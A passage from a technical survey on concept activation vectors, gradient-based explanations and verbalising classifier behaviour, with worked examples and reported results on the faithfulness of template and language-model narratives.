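S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f(x) stands for the activations and h computes the zebra logit from them. It is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the "striped" direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs with a positive S(x), which makes it a sign share for a concept instead of a feature.

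Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the rest of the network computes the zebra logit as 2a₁ − a₂ + a₁a₂. Striped photographs have average activations of (1.6, 0.8) and random ones of (1, 0). The difference between these averages, (0.6, 0.8), can serve as the concept vector, a simple alternative to training a classifier. Four zebra photographs give the following results.

| Activations | Gradient of the logit | Concept sensitivity |
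|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.2 |
| (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| (−1, 1) | (3, −2) | 0.2 |
| (0, −1) | (1, −1) | −0.2 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A program could write, "For most zebra photographs, a more striped appearance raises the network's zebra score."

Any set of photographs produces some vector, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from a meaningless direction. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the scores with those of vectors trained on random images. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the test rejected it, and "striped" scored highest in every layer that passed.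 The test shows whether a score differs consistently from 0.5, not by how much. With 500 runs, an average score of 0.52 can be significant even though the concept raises the logit for barely more than half of the photographs.

TCAV differentiates the logit of one class, which can rise while the class's probability falls, so the word "score" in the example sentence cannot simply become "probability". If zₖ is the logit of class k and pₖ its probability, the probability changes along v at the rate

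pₖ(∇zₖ · v − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ · v).

The sum is the average rate for all the logits, weighted by probability. Suppose "zebra" and "tiger" each have probability 0.5, and moving towards "striped" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the tiger logit at a rate of 3. The zebra probability then falls at a rate of 0.5, yet TCAV counts the photograph as evidence that stripes favour "zebra". Differentiating the probability or the log-odds at the same layer avoids this and needs no other change to the method.

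### Comparing the scores with a known answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions at the bottom. The captions usually named the object in one training set and were wrong more often in others. Each network could learn to rely on the picture, the caption or both. To find out which, they removed the captions and measured how far accuracy fell.

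For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, some networks relied on the caption. The TCAV score for the picture and the accuracy without captions both rose with the share of wrong captions.

Fifty people then looked at saliency maps of two of the networks, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, and rated how important the picture and the caption were. They identified the more important one only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The result counts against saliency maps, but the participants did not do the same task with TCAV scores, so it does not show that readers would have understood those better.

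A less controlled test used a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the scores were high for the signs doctors use and low for an irrelevant one. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm doctors associate with grade 2 also scored high, and the network did often mistake grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. She would have learned what to correct from a sentence such as "Aneurysms raise the score for grade 1 in most grade 1 images."

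### Scores that vary between runs

In the example with two activations, a different random set might turn the concept vector by about 4 degrees, to (0.545, 0.839). The sensitivity of the third photograph then drops from 0.2 to −0.04, and the TCAV score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. A program would now write "in half of them" instead of "in most photographs", although the network is the same.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the vector shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experimental results with images, tables, text and combinations of images and text were consistent with this. In most settings, however, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to borderline inputs, where the sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny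 change in the vector flips the sensitivity's sign.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the sensitivity of one input as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability that this sensitivity is positive is Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the concept has no effect, μ is zero and the probability stays at one half, even though adding examples (increasing N) makes the estimate more precise.

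The two groups recommend different remedies. Wenkmann and Garreau divide the random examples into several sets and average the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of sets. Schnoor and colleagues use all the examples for one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote by

Φ(S(x) / τ(x)),

where τ(x) is the standard error of the sensitivity. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. If τ is 0.4 for all four zebras, a sensitivity of 1.2 counts as almost 1 and a sensitivity of 0.2 as 0.69. Turning the vector by 4 degrees then lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.60, less than half the drop in the original score.

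These recommendations apply to different scoring methods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Averaging several runs helps if the program counts signs, but with soft votes it can use all the examples to compute one vector. Soft votes also suit a written summary better because they count weak effects less than strong ones. Both remedies address only chance variation in the examples. If every example of "striped" is also an animal, a larger sample will give a very stable vector, but it will still represent striped animals rather than stripes in general.

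### Examples, layers and entangled concepts

The analyst names a concept after a set of examples, but the vector may represent something else. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and built vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular streaks. When the contrast was random skin images, the linear classifiers for these medical concepts were 50–65% accurate, little better than guessing. When it was images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark image corners, which have no medical meaning, reached 80–90%. A program should leave out concepts that the linear classifier cannot recognise, and name the contrast in each sentence it writes, as in "compared with lesions without streaks".

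High accuracy alone is not enough either. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) treats accuracy as a measure of how far the network has encoded a concept, while TCAV is meant to test whether the concept contributes to the prediction. The paper also presents an attack that manipulates TCAV, so an auditor should not rely on scores that the model's owner supplies.

The results also depend on the layer analysed. According to the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), analysts usually choose a deep layer, but some concepts may be easier to find in earlier ones. Nicolson and colleagues found that the concept "cross" seemed to favour a class in one layer and count against it in another, although the linear classifiers were over 93% accurate in both.

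To measure such conflicts, they scored each pair of concept and class from 0, when half the layers point each way, to 1, when all agree. The average was 0.841 for a network trained on artificial shapes and 0.868 for one trained on photographs. Only 5.5% and 2.1% of the scores were 0, but 23% and 14% were 0.5 or lower. For these pairs, an analyst summarizing one layer could easily have reported the opposite direction by picking another layer.

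*GCAV* (2025) addresses this by building one global vector per concept and translating it back into each layer with a trained decoder, so the concept has a common meaning across layers. However, agreement between the resulting scores is weaker evidence than agreement between separately trained vectors, because the scores share a source. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and a cautiously designed program would report a direction only when most layers agree.

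Concepts that occur together are harder to separate. Nicolson and colleagues generated images in which only triangles could be red, though they could also be other colours. A network trained on these images had to recognise striped triangles of any colour. It recognised all 2,374 in the test set, so it probably did not rely on red. TCAV nevertheless gave "red" a high score, because the vector for "red" partly pointed towards "triangle". When the colour and shape always occurred together, the two vectors became almost identical.

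Kim and colleagues address this with a relative vector, which separates a concept from related ones, such as striped textures from dotted and meshed ones, instead of from random images. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) changes existing vectors so that those of correlated concepts are at right angles. Both methods need some examples in which one concept occurs without the other. If red objects are always triangles, no calculation can show which of the two the network uses, and an accurate summary would have to refer to "red triangles".

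How the vector is calculated can also introduce errors. A linear classifier finds the direction that best separates the examples, and that direction may include noise that merely helps separate them. Using the difference between the two averages avoids this, and it gave the most stable vectors for a given computing time in Wenkmann and Garreau's test on tabular data. *ConEx* (2026) uses this difference for saliency maps that show where a named concept matters. The vector can also include location unintentionally. If the examples have stripes only on the left, the result is a vector for "stripes on the left". To detect this, Nicolson and colleagues plot how much each part of the image contributes to the vector.

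### Replacing one word with another

Text suggests a different kind of direction, from one word to another. If a review contains the word a, with embedding eₐ, and an analyst wants to know what would happen with the word b in its place, the gradient gives the first-order estimate

p(b) − p(a) ≈ ∇p · (e_b − eₐ),

where ∇p is the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass provides the gradient, and each further word costs only a dot product, so a program can estimate the effect of every word in the dictionary. The result also has a natural wording: "Replacing 'dull' with 'brilliant' would raise the predicted probability of a positive review."

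Like a change of category, however, replacing a word is a large step, and the slope can change along the way. Suppose the logit rises steadily from −2 at "dull" to 3 at "brilliant". The probability then rises from 0.12 to 0.95, an increase of 0.83, but the gradient at "dull" predicts an increase of only 0.52. For the reverse replacement, the gradient at "brilliant" predicts a decrease of only 0.23. Using the gradient of the logit would remove the error in this example, but in a real network the logit's slope also changes between two words, and the estimate can have the wrong sign. It is safer to use the estimates to select promising replacements, run the classifier on them, and report the measured changes.

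In *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke (2021) objects more generally to gradients for text. Vocabulary and text length are both finite, so the possible texts form a finite set of separate points in the embedding space, each with a neighbourhood that contains no other text. The classifier will receive no other input from this neighbourhood, but the gradient describes only how its output changes there. Images differ in this respect, because a slightly altered photograph is still a photograph. Harbecke concludes that gradient-based explanations are "not theoretically justified in NLP" (natural language processing).

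The argument shows only that the gradient is not guaranteed to be right. Digital images also consist of separate points, since a pixel has a limited number of brightness levels, but neighbouring images are much closer together than neighbouring texts. Harbecke accepts that the slope at a text can indicate what happens further away if the function is smooth enough, but insists that the analyst check this first. Hechtlinger's rule for film reviews passed one such check, as its averaged gradients reproduced nearly all of the network's labels.

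The same gap affects a common way of scoring words, which is to give each embedding coordinate a value and add up the values for each word. If the values are gradient times embedding, the total estimates the effect of replacing the word with a vector of zeros, which usually doesn't correspond to any word.

Harbecke's alternative replaces a word with others that are plausible in that position according to a language model. The word's relevance is the original prediction minus the average prediction for the replacements, weighted by their plausibility. If the review scores 0.12 with "dull", the replacements might be "good" (weight 0.5, prediction 0.80), "long" (0.3 and 0.40) and "brilliant" (0.2 and 0.95). Their weighted average is 0.71, so the relevance of "dull" is −0.59. The summary would be "The word 'dull' makes a positive rating less likely than other words that fit here." The method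 uses no gradient, and unlike deleting the word, it keeps the review grammatical. The result depends on which replacements the language model generates.

### Describing where two classifiers disagree

Gradients can also help find examples for a language model to describe. Malladi, Menon and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Explaining Differences Between Model Pairs in Natural Language through Sample Learning*. Their system, SLED, explains in words where two classifiers for the same task agree and disagree.

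SLED starts from a random input s and changes it in small steps to reduce

L = α · CE(f₁(s), f₂(s)) + β · d(s).

CE is the cross-entropy between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities, which grows as they differ more. With α = −1 the search moves towards disagreement, and with α = 1 towards agreement. The last term keeps the input realistic by penalising d(s), the input's distance from ten real examples, adjusted for how the features vary together. Its weight β is 10 when the input is too far away and 0.05 otherwise. The search ends when the input is close enough to the real examples and the classifiers' labels differ (for α = −1) or match (for α = 1). GPT-4o, a large language model, then receives both sets of inputs and describes what distinguishes them.

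Text requires two more steps. The classifiers use different embeddings, so SLED learns a linear translation between them. The search also ends at a vector that is not a sentence, which is Harbecke's problem, so SLED has a language model write 50 sentences for each of several subcategories of the task and picks the one nearest to the vector. According to the resulting summary for two hate speech detectors, they disagree on frustration, sarcasm and ironic criticism of social problems, and agree on constructive and respectful texts.

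Malladi and colleagues tested SLED on ten tabular tasks with four kinds of classifier, and on three text tasks (hate speech, film reviews and sentiment) with seven language networks. A second language model read each explanation and predicted whether the classifiers would agree on a given input. Faithfulness is the second model's accuracy on the inputs the explanation was based on, and simulatability is its accuracy on unseen real inputs, half of which the classifiers disagreed on.

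The baselines for the tables included LIME and Anchors, which finds if-then rules for single predictions. Both explained an extra classifier trained to predict disagreement. MaNtLE, a language model trained to write explanations, and MaNtLE-PF, a variant designed to be more faithful, described each classifier separately. The baseline for text was a language model with access to all the training data.

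| Data | Method | Faithfulness | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | SLED | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Tables | MaNtLE-PF | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Tables | MaNtLE | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Tables | LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Tables | Anchors | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Text | SLED | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Text | Language model with training data | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The simulatability scores are the fairer comparison, because each method's faithfulness was measured on its own choice of inputs. SLED's explanations clearly contain information about unseen cases. The tabular baselines do no better than guessing, but they were designed to explain one classifier or one prediction, so beating them is not a demanding test. The text baseline is stronger, and SLED's lead over it is smaller.

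Without the distance term, which keeps inputs realistic, average simulatability on the tables fell by 19 percentage points, to little better than guessing on most tasks. The choice of language model mattered less, with simulatability between 0.71 and 0.74 for four OpenAI models. The car evaluation, tic-tac-toe and nursery application tasks had faithfulness scores of only 0.53 to 0.55. Their features are categories, and a gradient search can end between two categories, which may explain the low scores.

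Ten people with a background in computer science also used the explanations to predict agreement and were right 63.5% of the time. They rated the explanations 3.86 out of 5 for clarity and 4.61 for informativeness. Some explanations are still hard to use. The one for wine quality lists ranges for about ten chemical properties, such as volatile acidity between 0.08 and 0.554.

SLED's sentences describe the inputs that the gradient search found, but not the slopes at those inputs. Suppose a rival lender calculates risk as sigmoid(2u + v), and both lenders use a threshold of 0.5. For an applicant at (−0.2, 0.9), the first lender calculates a risk of 0.36 and the rival calculates 0.62. A search like SLED's could find many such applicants, and the language model could correctly write "The lenders disagree about applicants with slightly below-average debt and many credit lines." That sentence would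 not mention that another credit line lowers this applicant's risk with the first lender and raises it with the rival. The derivatives with respect to v, −0.046 and 0.235, show this, but SLED gives the language model only the examples.

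## Turning gradient statistics into sentences

After a program averages the gradients and divides the inputs into regions, it has a table of numbers for every feature. Verbalisation turns these numbers into sentences. A readable summary omits most of the table, so it can mislead even when every number is correct.

### Decisions behind a sentence

Every sentence about an effect needs a feature and a direction. It may also need a size, a condition or an exception, depending on how much the effect varies between cases. The table below gives a rule for each decision and applies it to the four applicants in the credit model, where one unit of u again stands for €10,000 of debt. The cut-offs are illustrative. An analyst should set cut-offs that suit the intended use, and do so before seeing the results.

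| Decision | Illustrative rule | Debt burden | Credit lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Add features in order of mean absolute gradient until they cover 75% of the total | 58% of the total, included | The other 42%, included |
| Direction | Count derivatives between −0.02 and 0.02 as "hardly changes"; state one direction if it holds for at least 90% of cases | Rises for 100% | Rises for 50%, falls for 50%, so no single direction |
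| Region | Otherwise split the cases, and keep the split if one direction reaches 90% in each part | Not needed | Rises for 100% with high debt, falls for 100% with low debt |
| Size | Give a size if the largest effect is at most twice the smallest | 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points per €1,000 | None, because the largest effect is over four times the smallest |
| Exceptions | If a few cases disagree, look for a property they share and name it | None | None in either region |

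Putting the results into fixed phrases gives a summary of three sentences:

"For all four applicants, each additional €1,000 of debt raises the predicted risk by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points. Having more open credit lines raises the predicted risk for applicants with high debt and lowers it for those with low debt. These results describe how small changes affect the prediction, and they do not show whether the lender's decision would change."

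The model's formula shows that the effect of credit lines reverses at exactly average debt, which would justify the broader terms "above average" and "below average". But these four applicants have debt far above or far below average, so a program that has only their gradients can write "high debt" and "low debt" but would need more applicants to justify the broader terms.

In a larger data set, the size rule should compare the 10th and 90th percentiles, since otherwise a single extreme case could remove the size from the summary. The rule for exceptions also becomes more important, because an effect can reverse in a group that makes up 5% of the cases and still pass the 90% rule. If a single property describes that group, as "steroid" did for the compounds containing epoxides, the program should add it after "except".

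The program should express doubt only when there is real doubt, for example because a region contains few cases or because the gradients come from an imitation of the classifier. If the program has calculated exactly that more debt raises the predicted risk for 93% of applicants, "More debt probably raises the predicted risk" wrongly suggests that the result is uncertain. The program should instead write "for 93% of applicants" or use a phrase with a fixed meaning, such as "nearly all" for 90% or more.

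A program that used only the average marginal effects would write "Predicted risk rises with debt and does not depend on the number of credit lines", which is wrong for all four applicants. Taking the direction from one statistic and the strength from another is just as risky. If three quarters of the applicants had high debt, the average marginal effect of credit lines would be positive (0.060) and the mean absolute gradient would still be 0.121. A program could then write "More credit lines raise the predicted risk, nearly three quarters as strongly as debt does." That sentence gives the wrong direction for a quarter of the applicants and overstates the average effect on the group by a factor of two. Under the rules in the table, 75% agreement is too low for a single direction, so the program would split the applicants by debt and avoid the error.

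### Templates

The oldest way to describe a classifier in words is to insert names and numbers into fixed phrases. *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) uses this method for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature's value by a learned coefficient and add up the results. The program calculates an effect and an importance for each feature. The effect is θᵢxᵢ, the coefficient times the feature's value in this case. The importance is the expected effect, θᵢ times the feature's average value among training cases of the predicted class. The program labels each number high positive, low or high negative, and the combination of labels determines the feature's role in the text.

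| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High positive importance | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| Low importance | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
| High negative importance | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

"High" features are roughly the smallest set that accounts for more than 75% of the total, calculated separately for positive and negative values. The program leaves out negligible features and describes each remaining feature with one of five interchangeable phrases for its role. It can add a Wikipedia definition of the feature, and it orders and connects the sentences using a statistical model of how sentences usually follow one another.

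These roles can show when a decision lacks the evidence that usually supports it. Suppose high debt accounts for most of a lender's refusals, but the lender refuses an applicant whose debt contributed almost nothing. The program would report debt as missing evidence, and a reader might then question the refusal. A gradient would not reveal that this refusal is unusual, because it compares the applicant with nearly identical ones.

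The program generates every core sentence from the coefficients by rule, so the text cannot contain an invented reason. However, the text omits numerical sizes and the effect of changing a feature. The method does not use probability gradients, although Biran and McKeown mention the explanation vectors of Baehrens and colleagues as an alternative. In a linear classifier, the coefficient θᵢ is the derivative of the score, so a program could add "rises" or "falls" without further calculation. Biran and McKeown acknowledge that several correlated features may each fall below the cut-off even though together they would be important evidence.

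Biran and McKeown tested the texts on a logistic regression that predicted whether a share price would rise over the next ten business days and was right 58.5% of the time. Thirty-three crowd workers answered 1,948 questions about whether to buy or avoid a share. They chose correctly in 23.9% of cases when they saw only the prediction, 28.7% with a chart of the features' effects, 29.1% with text and 32.2% with both. The improvement from adding text to the chart was statistically significant, but the difference between text alone and the chart alone was not. Even with both, the workers did much worse than the 50% that tossing a coin would achieve on average. Biran and McKeown suggest that the workers behaved like fearful investors and bought too rarely.

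Other template systems describe curves, which brings them closer to statements about direction. Izdebski's *Explanations in natural language* presents an R function that turns a curve of predictions into text. The curve can show how one case's prediction changes as a feature varies, or the average over many cases. The user can choose whether to include numbers and how large a change must be to count as significant. The function needs no derivatives, so it also works for tree ensembles, such as the example's random forest, which predicts which Titanic passengers survived. However, it describes only one feature at a time, so a text about the flat average curve for credit lines would not mention the two groups of applicants.

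Niland (2022), in *Natural Language Explanations*, built text modules for partial dependence and accumulated local effects. Of the template systems, this comes closest to putting gradient statistics into words. Participants found text and plot together more useful than either alone. The combination also suits gradient summaries, because the plot can show the shape of a curve and the text can give its direction.

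A template's structure can itself introduce bias. According to R-bloggers' *Tell Me a Story*, a description should be persuasive as well as intelligible, and its fixed structure of introduction, argument and conclusion draws on strategies for winning debates. Debaters select evidence for one side, whereas a gradient summary has to give equal prominence to applicants whose risk falls and those whose risk rises.

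Some systems describe a classifier in words without analysing gradients. *ExpliClas*, a web service for classifiers built with the Weka software, combines text and graphics. Its global explanations list properties such as the number of classes and the accuracy, while its local explanations describe how a decision tree handles a single case. The global overview is readable, but properties like these do not include the direction of a feature's effect.

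Aquino's (2020) dissertation, *Natural language explanations of classifier behavior*, presents NaLax, a package that takes a classifier and generates text about its internal behaviour for users with limited technical knowledge. An earlier conference paper with the same title reports that a group of users evaluated the text positively. Neither abstract mentions gradients, so NaLax cannot count as an example of turning gradients into text. The positive evaluation also does not establish that the text describes the classifier accurately.

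### Generators trained on expert narratives

Template texts can be repetitive. Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei, in *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, instead trained language models to imitate human experts. They collected attributions for classifiers trained on 40 data sets, using four methods including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. Eight computer scientists wrote 700 narratives from charts of these scores. After manual checks, 469 were judged accurate enough to keep, and the rest, about a third, were discarded.

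Each training example pairs a line of text with the expert's narrative. The line gives the class probabilities, the most influential features with their scores, and separate lists of positive and negative features. The narratives average 188 words. Burton and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained language models, BART and T5, on these pairs. They replaced feature names with shuffled codes such as F4, so that the models would learn to use the scores rather than memorise facts about particular features. A simple program restored the real names afterwards.

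They then checked the narratives that several versions of BART generated for 30 test cases. The table shows the share of sentences with an error for the versions with the most and fewest errors overall.

| Type of sentence | Most errors overall | Fewest errors overall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class and probability | 12% | 9% |
| Most influential features | 14% | 14% |
| Named groups of features | 53% | 40% |
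| Unnamed groups, such as "all the remaining features" | 79% | 53% |
| Summary | 44% | 14% |
| All sentences | 42% | 25% |

The better version was a larger model that received at most ten features and had trained on ten copies of each narrative, each with newly shuffled codes. It could usually copy a probability or name the top features, but about half of its sentences about groups, such as "all the remaining features", were wrong. A summary that divides applicants into regions also describes groups, though of cases rather than features.

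Automatic quality scores can fail to reflect such errors. Burton and colleagues compared the generated texts with the experts' narratives using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences. The trained models scored between 0.14 and 0.18, while a fixed template scored 0.05, even though the template copied every name and sign directly from the input and so could not misreport them. A text can score higher on BLEU by resembling an expert's style, whether or not its claims are correct.

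In a separate test, the models answered short questions about the scores. T5 was right 91% of the time and BART 73%. When asked which of the most influential features were positive, T5 was right in 85% of cases, although the input already listed the positive features. Answers had to match exactly, so one wrong character in a feature's code counted as an error. A simple program can easily select the right items from the two lists, so a trained generator is a poor choice for this part of the task.

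A model can also learn misleading wording from the experts' texts. One narrative describes a predicted probability of 94.37% as a 94.37% likelihood that the classification is correct. This holds only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about 94% of such cases belong to the predicted class. A generator trained on such texts would repeat the claim for every classifier, whether or not it is well calibrated.

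### Word scores in prose

Text classifiers require other decisions, because each word in a review may have its own score. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of putting such scores into words. They used integrated gradients to score words for BERT, a language model, after it had been trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and news articles by topic. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018) had earlier generated texts from LIME scores in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*.

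Feldhus and colleagues separate two questions about fidelity. The scores may or may not match the classifier, and the sentences may or may not match the scores. Verbalisation can only preserve the accuracy of the scores it receives, so even a flawless sentence may describe the classifier incorrectly. They also measure how much of the information a sentence retains:

coverage = Σ |scores of the words mentioned| / Σ |scores of all words|.

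The search-based method looks for phrases instead of single words. It moves a window along the text, tries different selections of words within the window, and keeps those whose scores are high enough. A template then turns the best selections into sentences. For example, a negative review might contain "the plot never really works", with word scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.40 in favour of the label "negative". The three highest-scoring words, "never", "works" and "plot", cover 93% of the total score. The phrase "never really works" covers only 88%, but a reader can immediately understand why it counts against the film.

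The other method gives the words and their scores to GPT-3.5, a large language model, with instructions to explain the prediction. The researchers removed the predicted label and close synonyms from GPT-3.5's explanations because they would have made the answer obvious. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics then guessed BERT's prediction from the text and one explanation. They also rated how helpful and how easy to understand each explanation was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

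| | Reviews, template | Reviews, GPT-3.5 | News, template | News, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | 87.5% | 94.1% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness | 4.46 | 5.80 | 4.65 | 5.63 |
| Ease of understanding | 4.67 | 5.88 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

Participants clearly preferred GPT-3.5's explanations. These explanations also led to more accurate guesses for film reviews, but to slightly less accurate ones for news articles, where participants still rated them more helpful. With a heatmap, which colours each word by its score, participants guessed correctly 79.8% of the time for news, more than with either kind of text. The differences for news are small, but they show that readers' understanding of a classifier needs to be tested even when they feel they understand it.

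GPT-3.5 also changed the evidence. One explanation replaced "good premise" with "bad premise", and another described two of the lowest-scoring words as important. The model interpreted negative scores correctly in all of the news explanations but in only 72.5% of the film-review explanations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the errors to the label "negative sentiment", because a word with a negative score counts against that label and may therefore be praise. The same confusion could arise with gradients. A language model is more likely to misread the entry "−0.197" for the class "negative" than the phrase "lowers the predicted probability of a negative review".

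The template method never misquotes a word or reverses a score, but its texts are repetitive and lack context. Participants valued the associations that GPT-3.5 adds, such as a link between certain words and positive emotions, but these come from its general knowledge of language and may be unrelated to BERT's calculation. Because both methods start from integrated gradients, neither describes what would happen if the text changed slightly.

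### Language models that read curves

Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024), in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, gave language models a more suitable input. They used generalised additive models, which add up one curve per feature. For a classifier of this type, the logit is

z = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d).

Where the curves are smooth, the derivative of the logit with respect to feature j is the slope of its curve, fⱼ′(xⱼ). All cases with the same value of feature j share this slope, regardless of their other features, and the probability changes in the same direction as the logit. If a language model reads a curve correctly, "The probability rises with age until 50 and then falls" is true for everyone. No subgroup can follow the opposite pattern, unlike in the credit model, where low-debt applicants do. The credit model multiplies u by v, so no sum of separate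 curves can reproduce it.

Bordt and colleagues report that language models can describe, interpret and debug additive models, and they provide an open-source interface called TalkToEBM. The language model can also answer questions, criticize the additive model and suggest hypotheses about the real phenomenon. Because the classifier is additive, its curves describe it completely, but the language model may still misread them. A hypothesis about why risk rises with age also goes beyond what the curve shows.

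Accumulated local effects can supply such curves for other classifiers. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) uses them to decompose a model's predictions into contributions from single features and pairs of features. It then fine-tunes a small language model on texts based on this decomposition and on a measure of each feature's importance. The approach works for any classifier because the decomposition needs only the classifier's outputs. Because it includes pairs, the decomposition can also capture interactions like the one between debt and credit lines.

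A feature's contribution to one prediction is the height of its effect curve, while the direction of its effect is the curve's slope. In Apley's census example, someone just past 50 is still near the top of the curve, so age contributes positively to the prediction, even though growing older lowers it. A generator therefore needs both numbers, clearly labeled.

### Pipelines from 2025 and 2026

Most recent systems pass attributions to a general-purpose language model. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) converts SHAP and LIME results into structured text instead of sending an image of a plot. The input includes the classifier's type and prediction, the direction of each feature's influence, and scores for the explanation's fidelity and stability. The language model therefore doesn't have to infer the direction from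 a sign, and it could use the scores to decide when to hedge, but the input format doesn't ensure that it uses either correctly.

Mannocci, Naretto and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, add medical knowledge to the text. Their classifier is a random forest that predicts diabetes, and LIME scores each of the patient's measurements. A language model can turn these scores into text using passages retrieved from a medical reference collection. It can also make its own prediction from the patient's data and explain it. In the first experiments, a filter showed the language model's own explanation only if the model and the forest predicted the same label, which happened in 82% of cases.

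The filter guarantees that the text supports the forest's label, but not that it describes how the forest reached that label. The forest might have relied on body mass index and the language model on glucose, and the text would still pass. The rewritten LIME scores are at least about the forest, so they are the safer basis for describing the classifier. Medical background can still help a reader, as long as the text keeps it separate from statements about the prediction.

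Language models also tend to change evidence to fit what would normally be expected. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) compared narratives from several language models with the SHAP scores behind them. The narratives almost always gave the correct predicted probability, but some gave the wrong sign for a feature's contribution. Of these sign errors, 86% turned a favourable feature into a reason for the unfavourable decision. On a German credit data set, 43% of the sign errors involved three values that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a "critical" credit history. In a credit narrative that *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audited, three of the four checkable claims had the wrong sign.

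*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* identifies two causes. Associations that a language model learned in training can override the scores, or the model can distort the facts to justify the decision. Both are especially harmful in an audit, where surprising directions are the most valuable. The pneumonia model described earlier associated asthma with lower risk. If a language model changed this to higher risk, the sentence would make medical sense but hide the fault an auditor needs to find.

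*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a check after the text is written. One language model extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative. The system compares them with the original SHAP table, and another language model turns any mismatch into revision instructions. Because this comparison uses fixed data, it can detect a reversed sign even in a fluent, plausible narrative. But the check depends on accurate extraction, and it can miss an unsupported explanation of why a feature matters, because the table contains only ranks, signs and values.

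### Probability gradients as input

No published system appears to give a language model the gradients of a predicted probability and ask it to summarise them. The closest are the systems of Feldhus and colleagues, which use integrated gradients, and those that produce text from accumulated local effects, which average local changes. SLED, which compares two classifiers, uses gradients to find examples but then discards the gradients. It is therefore unknown how well a language model would summarise raw probability gradients.

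The results for related inputs suggest using rules for the arithmetic and the decisions, and a language model only for the wording. For the credit model, the rules would produce a record such as "feature: open credit lines; condition: high debt; direction: raises predicted risk; share: all applicants examined; size: omitted", and another for low debt. A template can turn these two records into acceptable sentences. A language model is more useful when there are dozens of records to order and connect, or when readers have different levels of knowledge.

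The check after generation would have to extract each statement's condition as well as its rank, sign and value. A check of signs alone could accept "More credit lines raise the predicted risk" because the sign is correct for applicants with high debt, even though the sentence omits that condition. The program should then match every statement to its record and reject the text if a record is missing or has been merged with another.

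## Testing whether the sentences match the model and help readers

A sentence about a classifier can be wrong because the numbers behind it are wrong or because the wording misstates them. For example, a program that differentiates a poor imitation of the credit model might get a negative derivative for debt and write that risk falls as debt rises, which matches the derivative but not the credit model. Another program might get the correct derivative, 0.197, and still write that risk falls.

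Comparing the text with the table of numbers detects only errors in how the text reports the numbers. To check whether the numbers describe the classifier correctly, an analyst has to change a case's features, run the classifier again and see whether the prediction moves as the numbers imply. An analyst can also compare the finished sentence directly with the classifier's behaviour. This tests the numbers and the wording together, but a failure doesn't reveal which is wrong. Even a correct sentence may not help readers predict the classifier's output, and only a test with readers can establish whether it does.

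### A credit narrative with three reversed directions

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng built a typical explanation system for loans and then audited one of its texts. Their data set contained 32,581 loan applications, about 22% of which had ended in default. The classifier combined four tree ensembles and a neural network and separated defaulters from other borrowers well, with an area under the curve of 0.954. The system calculated SHAP and LIME scores for each feature, rescaled them, and averaged them.

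A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then received the predicted probability, the applicant's details and the four features with the largest averaged scores. The prompt gave each score with its sign and stated in words whether the feature increased or decreased the risk.

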